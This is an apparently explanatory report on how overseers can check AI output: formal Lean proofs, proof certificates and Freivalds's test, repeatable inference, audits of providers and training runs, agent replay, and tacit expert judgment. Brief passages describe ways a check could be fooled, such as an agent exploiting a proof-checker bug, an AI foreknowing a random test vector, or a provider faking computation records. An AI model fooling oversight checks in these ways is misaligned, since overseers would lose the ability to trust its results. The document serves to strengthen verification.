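A statement that is too strong is easier to catch. Fermat's Last Theorem says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* has no solutions in positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a formal mathematics blog, gives a version that lets *a*, *b* and *c* be any natural numbers. In Lean these include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false and nobody can prove it. A successful proof rules out mistakes that make a statement false, but not mistakes that make it weaker.

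Reading the definitions can be a big job. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library that AI systems wrote. According to Xena, the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. The proof is good evidence against some mistakes. If a definition described the wrong group, the right one would probably be missing from the list and the theorem would be false. But if a definition let in too many groups, the theorem would be weaker and could still have a valid proof.

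In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large formalisation effort but worry about calls to do it as quickly as possible. They think doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.

The overseer also needs to know which axioms, or assumptions accepted without proof, the theorem depends on. Most work in Lean uses three standard axioms, but anyone can add others, including the desired theorem itself, which could then be proved in one line. Lean also lets users write `sorry` in place of a missing proof, and the file still compiles, though with a warning. The command `#print axioms` lists everything the theorem assumes, so it reveals both problems.

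The kernel could have a bug too. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike in bugs found in Lean's kernel and other checkers in 2026, when AI models became good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing the proof. Breitner, who works on Lean, hasn't seen an agent do this without being told to. The usual precaution is to run several checkers written by different programmers, since they are unlikely to all have the same bug.

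Finally, someone has to build the proof, which means compiling all of its files. A Lean file is also a program, so the overseer should isolate it like any other unfamiliar code. The proof's size can also be an obstacle. When Anthropic asked the Xena post's author to look at Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's own machine ran out of memory, and the author declined to say anything about the proof until Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, on which the proof compiled.

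### Checking the Riemann hypothesis

The most demanding test of these methods so far is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 question about the zeta function, ζ. When *s* is greater than 1, ζ(*s*) is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and mathematicians have extended the function to all complex numbers except 1. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part ½. If true, this would tightly limit how irregularly the prime numbers are spread.

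On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. Reading it at one line per second without a break would take more than six months.

The statement, however, takes only a minute to read. It was also in Mathlib before the proof existed, thanks to a project that Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, so neither Alpöge nor Claude had a chance to weaken it. It has five parts:

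| Lean | English |
|---|---|
| `∀ (s : ℂ)` | For every complex number *s*, |
| `riemannZeta s = 0` | if ζ(*s*) = 0 |
| `¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)` | and *s* isn't −2, −4, −6 or any other negative even number |
| `s ≠ 1` | and *s* isn't 1, |
| `s.re = 1 / 2` | then the real part of *s* is ½. |

The fourth part is there because every function in Lean must have a value everywhere. ζ has no value at 1, so Mathlib's construction gives it one, about −0.977. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* recounts that Loeffler's first version left out this part and that two other mathematicians pointed out the problem at 1. If the arbitrary value had been 0, the statement would have been false for a reason unrelated to primes. Since it isn't 0, the statement means the same with or without the fourth part.

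On the day of the release, Andrew Sutherland of MIT began publishing the results of checks on the proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports these among others:

| Check | Problem it could reveal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compile every file | Missing or broken code | All 175,187 compiled |
| List the axioms | An unproved assumption | Only the three standard axioms |
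| Compare the Mathlib files with the official copies | An altered definition | All 8,322 identical |
| Replay every file through Lean's kernel | A step the kernel had not accepted | No rejections |
| Run independent checkers | A bug in Lean's kernel | Three accepted the proof |
| Compare the statements with a separate file that uses only Mathlib | A proof of a different theorem | All five theorems matched |

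One of the three independent checkers took about 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and another took just over three minutes on 64. Two older checkers couldn't process the proof because they didn't support a construction it uses. Sutherland recorded this separately from a rejection, and a newer version of one of these two checkers accepted the proof.

A couple of slower checks were still running that evening. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the statement and the proof were correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code and got the same file of raw proof steps. Because that file contains no executable code, running the checkers on it kept anything malicious in the Lean source from interfering with them.

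The certification covers only the Riemann hypothesis. The release also contains a second version of the hypothesis and three theorems that extend it to Dirichlet L-functions, which are relatives of ζ. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, checked all five and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the files compiled, the theorems used only the standard axioms, and both Lean's kernel and an independent one accepted the proof. The statements of the three extra theorems came from the release instead of Mathlib, so they needed a closer reading, and Rubinstein published an explanation of why they correctly express the intended results.

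Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, a coding agent from the company whose AI had found the proof. This is not a worry, because the verdicts came from the checkers rather than from an AI model. Both mathematicians also published what others need to repeat the checks.

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version with about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein checked this version too, and six kernels accepted it after a five-hour run. The text of the statements is identical in the two versions, but the versions use different releases of Mathlib. According to Artificial Wasteland, Sutherland found differences in some lower-level definitions and noted that nobody had formally checked that the two versions were equivalent. An overseer who has checked the first version still has to check the second,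 though this doesn't cast doubt on either proof.

### Manuscripts with and without formal proofs

OpenAI's release of 722 mathematical manuscripts on 6 October 2026 was much harder to assess. An unreleased model produced the manuscripts, which covered 372 problems by the count in Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI said it was sharing Lean proofs for many of the results and would add more as it obtained them. About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, whereas every result in OpenAI's earlier release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, had a Lean proof.

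OpenAI withdrew three of the papers within a day because of a sign error. None of the three had Lean code. A formal proof would almost certainly have exposed the error, since Lean's kernel would have rejected the step with the wrong sign. The three withdrawals are weak evidence of how many other papers are wrong, because nobody could have read hundreds of research papers carefully in a day. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an outside guide to the release, notes the repository's warning that some unformalised results "could have issues".

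A paper's Lean code may prove something other than its main theorem. Xena counted 290 theorems with code and found that in around 38 cases, or about 13%, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, in full generality. The main theorem in its code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which is impressive but falls short of the full conjecture. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main result, but an overseer who saw that the code compiled could easily conclude that Lean had checked the proof of the full conjecture.

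The overseer can therefore sort such a collection by comparing each paper's main claim with its formal statement. If they match and the other checks pass, the claim is settled. If the formal statement is weaker, only that weaker result is settled, and an expert has to read the rest of the paper.

### Certificates that are cheaper than the answer

A formal proof is one kind of certificate, which is extra information that makes an answer easy to check. Many certificates are far simpler. If an AI system says that 8,051 isn't a prime number, it can add that 8,051 = 83 × 97. Finding those factors by hand takes a while, but the overseer can check them with one multiplication.

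A certificate can also show that nothing better exists. Suppose a workshop earns 3 units of profit per table and 2 per chair. It can make at most four items a day, of which at most two can be tables. An AI system recommends two of each, for a profit of 10. The overseer can easily confirm that the plan is allowed, but also wants to know whether another plan would earn more. If *x* is the number of tables and *y* the number of chairs, the limits are

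*x* + *y* ≤ 4

*x* ≤ 2

Doubling the first limit and adding the second gives 3*x* + 2*y* ≤ 10. The left side is the profit, so no plan can earn more than 10. The certificate is the two multipliers, 2 and 1. Problems with thousands of variables can have certificates of the same kind if the profit and the limits are linear and the quantities can be fractions.

Some checks need no help from the AI system. Suppose it has multiplied two large tables of numbers, the matrices *A* and *B*, and reports the product *C*. The overseer can check *C* with a test that the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds devised in the 1970s, which takes much less computation than redoing the whole multiplication with other software. The overseer draws a random list of zeros and ones, *r*, multiplies it by *B*, multiplies the result by *A*, and compares the answer with *C* times *r*. If *C* is correct, *A*(*Br*) and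 *Cr* are always equal.

Take a small example in which one entry of *C* is wrong:

```
A = 1 2      B = 5 6      C = 19 22
    3 4          7 8          43 51     (the 51 should be 50)
```

If *r* is (0, 1), then *Br* is (6, 8) and *A*(*Br*) is (22, 50), but *Cr* is (22, 51), so the test exposes the error. If *r* is (1, 0), *A*(*Br*) and *Cr* are both (19, 43), so the wrong product passes. Of the four possible choices of *r*, only (0, 1) and (1, 1) expose the error.

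A wrong product never passes a round with a probability above one half. To see why, let *D* be the difference between the true product and *C*. If *C* is wrong, *D* has at least one entry *d* that isn't zero. Suppose the overseer draws the digit of *r* that multiplies *d* last. In that row, *Dr* equals some number *k*, fixed by the other digits, if the last digit is 0, and *k* + *d* if it is 1. These can't both be zero, so at least one of the two equally likely digits exposes the error. After 20 independent rounds, the probability that a wrong product has passed every time is at most

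(1/2)²⁰ = 1/1,048,576

which is less than one in a million.

Each round takes three multiplications of a matrix by a list. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, 20 rounds take about 6 billion elementary multiplications, compared with a trillion for the usual way of multiplying the matrices.

The overseer has to draw *r* themselves, after receiving *C*. An AI system that had *r* = (1, 0) in advance could put any numbers in the second column of *C* and still pass the test. Rounded decimals can't be compared exactly, so the overseer needs a tolerance, and a small enough error can then go undetected. The test also can't show whether *A* and *B* were the right matrices to multiply.

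For many other claims, nobody knows of a short certificate, and an overseer may need another approach, such as a debate between AI systems.

### Programs with proofs

Proof assistants can also check that a program meets its specification, an exact statement of what the program is supposed to do. If the specification for a program that sorts a list of numbers requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list would meet this specification, and Lean would accept a proof that it does. The specification must also require that the output contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times.

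Sorting is unusual in having such a short and complete specification. Someone could prove that a program computes the mean of the first column correctly for every possible data file, and the program would still average in the −99 that marks a missing reading. To prevent this, the specification would have to define which values count as missing, and its author can learn that only from someone who knows the data. The proof rules out coding errors, but the overseer still has to judge whether the specification is right.

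A specification for the checkers is easier to write. They must never accept a proof of a false statement. In 2026 Breitner created con-leche, one of the checkers that Sutherland used on the Riemann hypothesis. It comes with a formal proof that it meets this specification, provided that standard set theory is sound. A checker that rejected every proof would also meet the specification, but the specification still covers the mistake that matters most to an overseer, accepting a bad proof.

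Commercial software can use the same methods. Cedar is Amazon Web Services' language for writing rules about who may access what. According to Lean's website, the company wrote a working model of Cedar in Lean and proved security properties of the model. It then compared the model with the production code by differential testing, which runs both on the same inputs and looks for different outputs. The proofs apply only to the model, so the evidence for the production code is no stronger than the tests. Even with perfect proofs and tests, Cedar will enforce a rule that a customer writes by mistake, such as one that gives everyone access to the payroll files.

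### Correct proofs that nobody understands

Mathematicians usually want to know why a theorem is true as well as whether it is. The checks on the Riemann hypothesis were finished within days, but explaining the proof is taking longer. Rubinstein is writing a guide in the style of a classical paper, with help from three AI models. The 265-page draft of 22 November reduces the hypothesis mainly to one inequality about prime numbers, and that inequality to 13 further assumptions, none of which it proves outright. The Lean code contains a complete proof, so this gap doesn't affect the theorem's truth, but it makes the ideas harder to reuse on other problems.

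An overseer who only needs to know whether the theorem is true can accept it without understanding the proof. A conference needs more than that, because its audience comes to learn new ideas. For this reason, the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, changed its rules for 2027. Its *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI tools have made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding them. Someone who writes such a paper probably couldn't explain the result well or describe the natural next steps.

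Each author may therefore appear on at most five submissions, and every paper needs a video of an author explaining it. The conference received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years. The organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 this time, and the STOC list shows 1,665.

According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, the video talk should last 20 to 30 minutes and cover the key ideas, the main difficulties and how the authors overcame them. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides, but a human author has to present the talk and should be visible in the recording. The video can't supply a proof missing from the paper. Reviewers don't have to watch it, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits, even if its proof is correct.

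A recorded talk is an imperfect test of understanding because an author could rehearse a script that an AI system wrote. Answering a reviewer's questions live would be harder to fake, but with 1,665 papers it would take far more of the reviewers' time.

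## Running the same model again

A lot of expert work doesn't produce a program or other artifact that an overseer can rerun. For example, an AI system might read a contract and give the client only a few paragraphs advising against signing it. The overseer can still run the model again with the same contract and the same request. If the second answer differs from the first, the reason may have nothing to do with the contract.

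### Why identical requests get different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it calculates a score for every token that could come next. The software running the model then usually picks one partly at random, favouring high scores, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the software always picks the highest-scoring token, so the same request should always produce the same text, but in practice the text often differs between runs.

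The scores come from long sums, whose rounded results depend on the order of the additions. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post that the AI company published in September 2025, gives an extreme example in Python, where `1e20` means 10²⁰:

```
(0.1 + 1e20) - 1e20     # gives 0.0
0.1 + (1e20 - 1e20)     # gives 0.1
```

Python keeps about 16 significant digits, so adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ changes nothing and the subtraction leaves 0. In the second line, the two large numbers cancel first, so the result is 0.1.

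A graphics processor that repeats a calculation will usually add the numbers in the same order, so rounding alone doesn't explain the different results. The order changes because of other customers' requests. A server groups requests that arrive at about the same time into a batch, and it splits up the sums differently for different batch sizes to keep the processor busy. The same request may run in a large batch at noon and alone at midnight, and the user can't see or control this.

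To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a model with public weights (the numbers that define it), at temperature 0. The lab got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", both of which are true because Queens is part of the city.

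The researchers then replaced the kernels, the small programs that carry out each calculation on the processor, with versions that add numbers in the same order regardless of the batch size. All 1,000 answers were now identical.

A rounding difference changes the text only when two tokens have nearly equal scores, but its effects spread because each new token depends on all the earlier ones. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) compared a Llama model's answers to requests run one at a time with its answers to the same requests on a busy server. The first few hundred tokens often matched, but after the first difference most pairs had almost no further run of matching tokens. An overseer should therefore compare the conclusions of two answers before their wording.

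### What repeatable output costs

Fixing the order of the additions makes a model slower. In Thinking Machines Lab's test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds normally and 55 seconds with the new kernels, or 42 after the researchers improved one of them. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports an average slowdown of about 34% in SGLang, an open-source program for running language models. SGLang also lets the user supply a seed, which makes answers repeatable even above temperature 0.

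Making one request's output repeatable slows every request in the batch. Gond and colleagues measured a server that produced 931 tokens per second for a batch of 11 requests. The batch's rate fell to about 415 when one of the 11 needed repeatable output.

The LLM-42 method writes tokens the fast way and checks them afterwards. It recalculates the scores in groups of a fixed size, so the additions always happen in the same order. It keeps the tokens up to the first mismatch, replaces the one that didn't match and continues from there. The check takes little time because a model can process many existing tokens at once but has to write new ones one by one. When one of the 11 requests had to be repeatable, the server produced 911 tokens per second.

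A "deterministic" setting doesn't always make the results identical. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested four such configurations of SGLang and vLLM, another widely used program. Three of the four produced identical scores in every test with a Llama model, but all four had some mismatched scores in every category of test with a Gemma model. A small difference in scores often leaves the text unchanged, however.

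Qin and colleagues also built their own system, Vosti, which passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. It comes with a machine-checked proof that the scores don't depend on how the server batches requests or reuses earlier calculations. Their specification deliberately leaves out correctness, so a system that produced the same wrong scores every time would satisfy it.

### Checking which model produced an answer

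An overseer who uses a hosted model also has to trust the provider to run the model it advertises. A provider can save money by quantizing the model, or storing each weight in fewer bits, such as 4 instead of 16. This can change the model's behaviour. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a test by Gao and colleagues in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models produced output that was statistically incompatible with the original weights.

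Requiring an exact match would wrongly flag honest providers because of rounding differences. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) instead measures the size of each disagreement. The method relies on a common way of picking tokens, in which the software draws a random number for each possible token, multiplies it by the temperature, adds the result to the token's score and picks the token with the highest total.

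The verifier feeds the provider's text through a trusted copy of the model and uses the provider's seed to add the same random numbers. For each position in the text, it then calculates

divergence = highest total − total for the provider's token

If the verifier would have picked the same token, the divergence is 0. Suppose the provider's text has "Queens", and the verifier's totals are 14.20 for "New" and 14.19 for "Queens". The divergence is 0.01, which rounding could easily cause. If the total for "Queens" were 9.20, the divergence would be 5, and the verifier would have reason to suspect a different model, seed or setting. The verifier averages these values over many tokens and compares the result with averages from honest runs.

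Over 98% of tokens matched exactly when the provider was honest. But a slightly altered model also picks the same token most of the time, so one sentence is rarely enough to detect the change. Within 300 tokens, the method distinguished 4-bit versions from the originals with a score above 0.999, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Some subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. With one model, differences between the honest providers' hardware were large enough to hide a change in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1.

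Karvonen and colleagues also tested a faster check that compares compressed records of the model's internal calculations. It detected 4-bit quantization from only two tokens. But the check shows only that the right model processed the text, so a dishonest provider could pass it by producing the text some other way and then running it through that model to generate the records.

Both checks need a trusted copy of the model, which customers of a closed model don't have. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), they can use statistical tests only to compare the service's output with their own earlier samples. This can show that something has changed, but not which model is running.

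### Replaying a training run

An overseer may also want to know whether a provider trained a model as agreed. Suppose a hospital pays a company to fine-tune a model (train it further) on the hospital's records. The company could skip some training steps and report plausible figures for them.

*REPLAYAUDIT* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a way to check a training run without repeating all of it. The provider records every step, regularly saves the complete state of the training, and seals the records with checksums when the run is over. The auditor then picks steps at random. For each one, the auditor restores the last saved state before it, repeats the training from there and compares the results with the records. As in Freivalds's test, the random choice has to come after the work is done, because a provider who knew which steps would be checked could do only those properly.

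Xia and colleagues planted three faults in a 100-step run and drew ten steps to check. The first seven passed. The eighth, step 35, failed because the recorded size of the model's update was zero, while the size in the replay was about 0.085. The audit stopped there, and separate checks aimed at the other two faults caught both. In other runs, they reproduced 2,100 training steps exactly on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The auditor needs matching hardware and software, and the repeatable arithmetic and record-keeping made training a 7-billion-parameter model 13% to 50% slower.

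This kind of audit can miss many faults. If five of 200 steps are faulty and the auditor draws ten at random, the chance of drawing at least one faulty step is only about 23%. The chance of detection is somewhat higher because the auditor also repeats the steps leading up to each one drawn.

Xia and colleagues tried favouring steps with unusual figures when choosing which to check. This cut the audit time by roughly half or more when the fault was a wrong learning rate (how strongly each step changes the model), but made the audit 38% longer in a test with skipped updates. They chose the sample sizes knowing where the faults were, which a real auditor wouldn't know.

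A passed audit is evidence only about the steps the auditor replayed, not about whether the finished model works well. If the hospital's records contain wrong diagnoses, the model may learn them even if the company trains it exactly as agreed.

Some developers release what anyone would need to check their work. *OPEN-1B* (2026) provides its model's training data, a saved state for every 100 steps and software that can repeat any step exactly on ordinary computers. Making the steps repeatable slowed the model's main calculations to several times slower than usual.

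### A model can repeat the same mistake

An overseer who receives advice not to sign a contract might ask whether this model produced the advice, whether it would give the same advice again, and whether the advice is right. Rerunning the model can help answer the first two questions, but it can't settle whether the advice is right.

Even the second question takes more replays than one might expect. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, considers a model that gives one answer 90% of the time and another answer 10% of the time. The chance that three runs all agree is

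0.9³ + 0.1³ = 0.73

and for eight runs it is about 0.43. Three matching answers are therefore weak evidence that the model would never give a different one.

A model can also give the same answer every time and be wrong. In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) gave three models a table of statistics on gene activity and asked them to select genes by stated rules, running each task ten times. One task was to list the top 20 from a group of borderline genes. Each model returned the same list in every run. Gemini 3's list matched the correct one, while Claude Opus 4.5's shared no genes with it. GPT-5.2's list had an overlap score of 0.14, which means five of its 20 genes were correct. In another task, in every run, Claude returned 20 gene names that weren't in the table.

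Running the model more times would not have exposed any of these errors. But selecting genes from a table by a stated rule takes only a few lines of code, so the overseer could have asked for that code and rerun it instead.

Disagreement between replays is more informative. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions that required combining facts from several passages. When a model's ten runs on a question followed at most two different sequences of actions, its answers were right 82% to 87% of the time, depending on the model. With four or more sequences, they were right 41% to 65% of the time. Part of the gap arises because easy questions produce both consistent behaviour and correct answers.

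An overseer could accept an answer only when three runs agree. For three of the four models, this raised accuracy to 87–88% but left around 40% of questions without an accepted answer. The fourth model's accuracy barely improved.

The errors that remain are mostly the consistent ones, and some models make more of those. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 61% of its errors on questions where it behaved consistently, compared with 25% for Llama 3.1 70B. A few of these "errors" were correct answers with different punctuation or wording. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) similarly reports that more self-consistent models were more likely to reproduce known clinical mistakes, after allowing for their medical knowledge. An overseer should therefore be careful about treating a model's consistency as a reason to trust it.

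### When the agent's sources have changed

Replay is harder to interpret when an AI agent uses tools. Suppose an agent searches the web in March and recommends a supplier. The overseer reruns the task in June and gets a different recommendation. Prices may have changed or a page may have disappeared, so the difference doesn't show that the March recommendation was wrong. *WebForge* (2026) cites an earlier finding that 12% of a sample of web tasks stopped working within a year.

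Comparing only the final answers can also hide differences in what the agent did. Khatchadourian had Claude Sonnet 4 handle 50 invented data problems three times each. All three runs reached the same decision in 84% of cases but used the same tools in the same order in only 26%. In one case, all three runs decided to quarantine a record with a negative trade price, but only one also called the tool for alerting a person. The 84% may be too high, because the software recorded "quarantine" whenever it couldn't find a valid decision in the agent's reply.

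To deal with changed sources, developers can save the response to every tool call and supply the saved responses during a replay. They can also save the model's own outputs, as *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) does. Replaying everything from the record reproduces the run exactly, but it doesn't call the model, so it can't show whether the model would act the same way again.

Such a recording is still useful for testing the software around the model. In one of Chawla and Koul's simulated incidents, an agent was asked to sell about $1,000 worth of shares but sold 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. A developer can replay the agent's recorded decision with a corrected version of the trading tool and confirm that the tool blocks the sale.

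To test the model, the overseer has to run it live with the recorded tool responses. This works only as long as the model makes the same calls as before. The system in *The Log is the Agent* (2026) finds a saved response by the tool's name and the exact content of the request, so a search with one word changed has no match. The overseer then needs a rule for handling unmatched requests, such as stopping the replay and recording where it diverged. Fetching a fresh result would mix newer information with information from the original run.

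A frozen copy of the data avoids this problem because it can also respond to new requests. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026) repeated 147 of an agent's logged calls on a frozen collection of web pages, and 144 returned the same rows. The other three limited the number of results, and ties at the cut-off allowed the database to return different ones. Nobody can freeze the whole web, though, so an agent that searches it freely will usually leave only a record of what it fetched.

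Recordings can miss things that affected the run, such as the time or a database that a tool read internally. They also can't undo actions such as sending an email. And whoever makes the recording could falsify it. As *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) points out about training records, sealing a record shows that nobody altered it later, but not that it came from the process it describes.

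If the recording is accurate and complete, the overseer can see the prices the agent saw in March and check whether the recommendation follows from them. But the recording won't show a cheaper supplier whose page the agent never opened.

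## Judgment that experts cannot write down as steps

A recording of an agent's searches shows which suppliers it looked at, but not why it judged one more reliable than another. Human experts often have trouble explaining such judgments too. Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist and philosopher, thought that all skilled work involves knowledge that is hard to explain, and wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* that "we can know more than we can tell". In *Tacit Knowing* (1962), he gives the example that people can ride a bicycle without being able to say how they keep their balance.

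In Polanyi's explanation, people can describe what they are attending to, but they also rely on many things that they are not attending to. Someone reading a letter, for example, attends to its meaning and relies on the shapes of the words without noticing them. He argued that focusing wholly on one such detail destroys its meaning. If so, even an honest expert who tries to list the grounds for a judgment will leave some out.

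An overseer can't rerun the steps behind a judgment if nobody has written them down. But knowledge can go unwritten for several reasons, some easier to overcome than others.

### Building a laser from written instructions

In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins studied how physicists learned to build the TEA laser, a new gas laser that, unlike earlier designs, could work at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory announced it in early 1970. Anyone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days. In the summer of 1971, Collins interviewed members of seven British laboratories that had built TEA lasers or were trying to.

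Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or phoned a laboratory that already had a laser, or had taken on someone who had worked there. Even a visit often wasn't enough, because the people who had built the laser didn't know which details mattered. One laboratory's laser worked because of the inductance of its transformer, which builders considered insignificant at the time. A Canadian physicist noticed this only because of earlier experience.

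Instructions could also be stricter than necessary. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A British laboratory found these electrodes impossible to make. Another laboratory had built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American one had done so with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

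Some of the silence was deliberate, because the laboratories were competing. Some answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing else. The early articles were also meant mainly to establish who had built the laser first. A later article was much more detailed, with scale drawings and part numbers. An American laboratory that set out to follow it first phoned the authors to check the tolerances, then decided to make the electrodes from a different material.

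Physicists who couldn't build a TEA laser could still tell whether one worked by switching it on. Similarly, an overseer can check a formal proof without being able to write one, but has no such test for advice not to sign a contract.

### Which kinds could be written down

Collins later divided tacit knowledge into three kinds. One kind, which *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* calls relational, is unstated only because of circumstances. For example, someone may be keeping a secret or may not realise what the other person needs to know. Much of the laser builders' tacit knowledge was relational, and people can write this kind down, at least a bit at a time.

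Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body, like the ability to balance on a bicycle. Collins thinks this too could be made explicit in principle. A scientific description of balancing wouldn't necessarily teach anyone to ride, but it might be enough to build a machine that can.

Collective tacit knowledge is part of a community's way of doing things. A machine can take over much of a master baker's work, but Collins argues that it can't judge how much a finished loaf may vary and still be acceptable, because that depends on a shared understanding of what bread should be like. Collins says this kind of knowledge can't be made explicit "as far as we can foresee", which leaves room for a future scientific explanation of social life.

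Most skilled work involves all three kinds. An overseer can often recover relational knowledge by asking for it. For example, if an AI system dropped a column of data without explanation, the reason may be simple to state. A claim that a contract's terms are unreasonable is harder to check, because what counts as reasonable depends partly on what people in that trade accept. No program the AI system hands over can settle by itself whether the terms are reasonable.

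### Formulas that match or beat the expert

Even when experts can't explain their judgments, a simple formula can sometimes reach equally good conclusions. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared how well human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, and statistical formulas predicted outcomes such as success at school and violent behaviour. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) reports that the formulas were more accurate in almost every case, although they used only some of the information that the clinicians had.

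In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues later combined the results of many more studies of health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average, but did substantially better in only 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

Those formulas were usually fitted to known outcomes. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, asked whether a formula could beat an expert if it was fitted only to that expert's own judgments. The data came from 29 clinical psychologists who had rated 861 psychiatric patients on a scale from least to most psychotic. They had worked only from each patient's 11 scores on a personality test. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a formula of this form:

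predicted rating = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*₁₁*x*₁₁

Here *x*₁ to *x*₁₁ are a patient's test scores, *b*₁ to *b*₁₁ are the weights given to them, and *b*₀ is a constant. Without using the patients' diagnoses, a computer chooses the values of *b* that minimize the sum of the squared differences between the predicted ratings and the psychologist's actual ratings.

Suppose there are only two scores and the fitted formula is 1 + 0.5*x*₁ + 0.2*x*₂. A patient who scores 8 and 5 gets a rating of 1 + 4 + 1 = 6. The psychologist might rate this patient 5 one afternoon when tired and 7 the next morning, but the formula always gives 6.

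Goldberg compared both sets of ratings with the patients' diagnoses, which were either psychosis or neurosis, an older term for conditions such as severe anxiety. Of the 29 formulas, 25 predicted the diagnoses better than the psychologists they came from, probably because a formula keeps the psychologist's general approach but removes the day-to-day inconsistency. The gain was small, though. The average correlation with the diagnoses rose from 0.28 to 0.31, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The average of all 29 psychologists' ratings did better, at 0.35, and a formula fitted to that average was no more accurate than the average itself.

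An overseer can rerun a fitted formula on the same scores, get the same rating, and see how the rating changes if one score is different. But the formula's weights are not the psychologist's reasons. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) shows why with results from five studies. Robyn Dawes and a colleague had tried formulas with random weights, deciding in advance only whether each score should count for or against the outcome. They had also tried putting the scores on a common scale and weighting them equally. The table shows how well each method's predictions correlated with the true values.

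| Prediction | Human judges | Formulas fitted to the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades, judged at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| The same grades, judged at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Professors' later ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

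Random weights beat the fitted ones in three of the five studies, and equal weights beat both in all five. If almost any weights work, a formula's success is weak evidence of how the expert thinks.

The ellipses are an especially clear example because the experimenters made up the rule. They gave each ellipse a value by multiplying pairs of features, such as its size and its greyness, and adding the results. A formula that added the features with equal weights was the wrong rule, but its predictions correlated 0.97 with the right values. Researchers call such formulas paramorphic, meaning they reproduce a judge's output without following the same process.

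A formula can also reproduce an expert's mistakes. If a lender wrongly distrusts companies from a certain town, a formula fitted to the lender's decisions will give the town a negative weight and apply it more consistently than the lender did.

Formulas don't always clearly outperform experts. In one study that Dawes describes, 43 loan officers used five financial ratios to judge which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. The officers were right 74% of the time on average, and formulas fitted to each officer's judgments were right 72% of the time. Goldberg reanalysed the data after rescaling some skewed ratios, and found that 72% of the formulas beat their loan officers. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone was right 80% of the time.

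Experts are still needed to choose what to measure, and often to do the measuring. Dawes cites a study in which doctors examined tissue samples from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. They recorded specific features of each sample and then rated the overall severity. The overall ratings did not predict how long patients survived, but a formula combining the recorded features did. An overseer could rerun that formula on the doctors' records, but could not rerun the trained judgment the doctors used to make those records.

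### When intuition deserves trust

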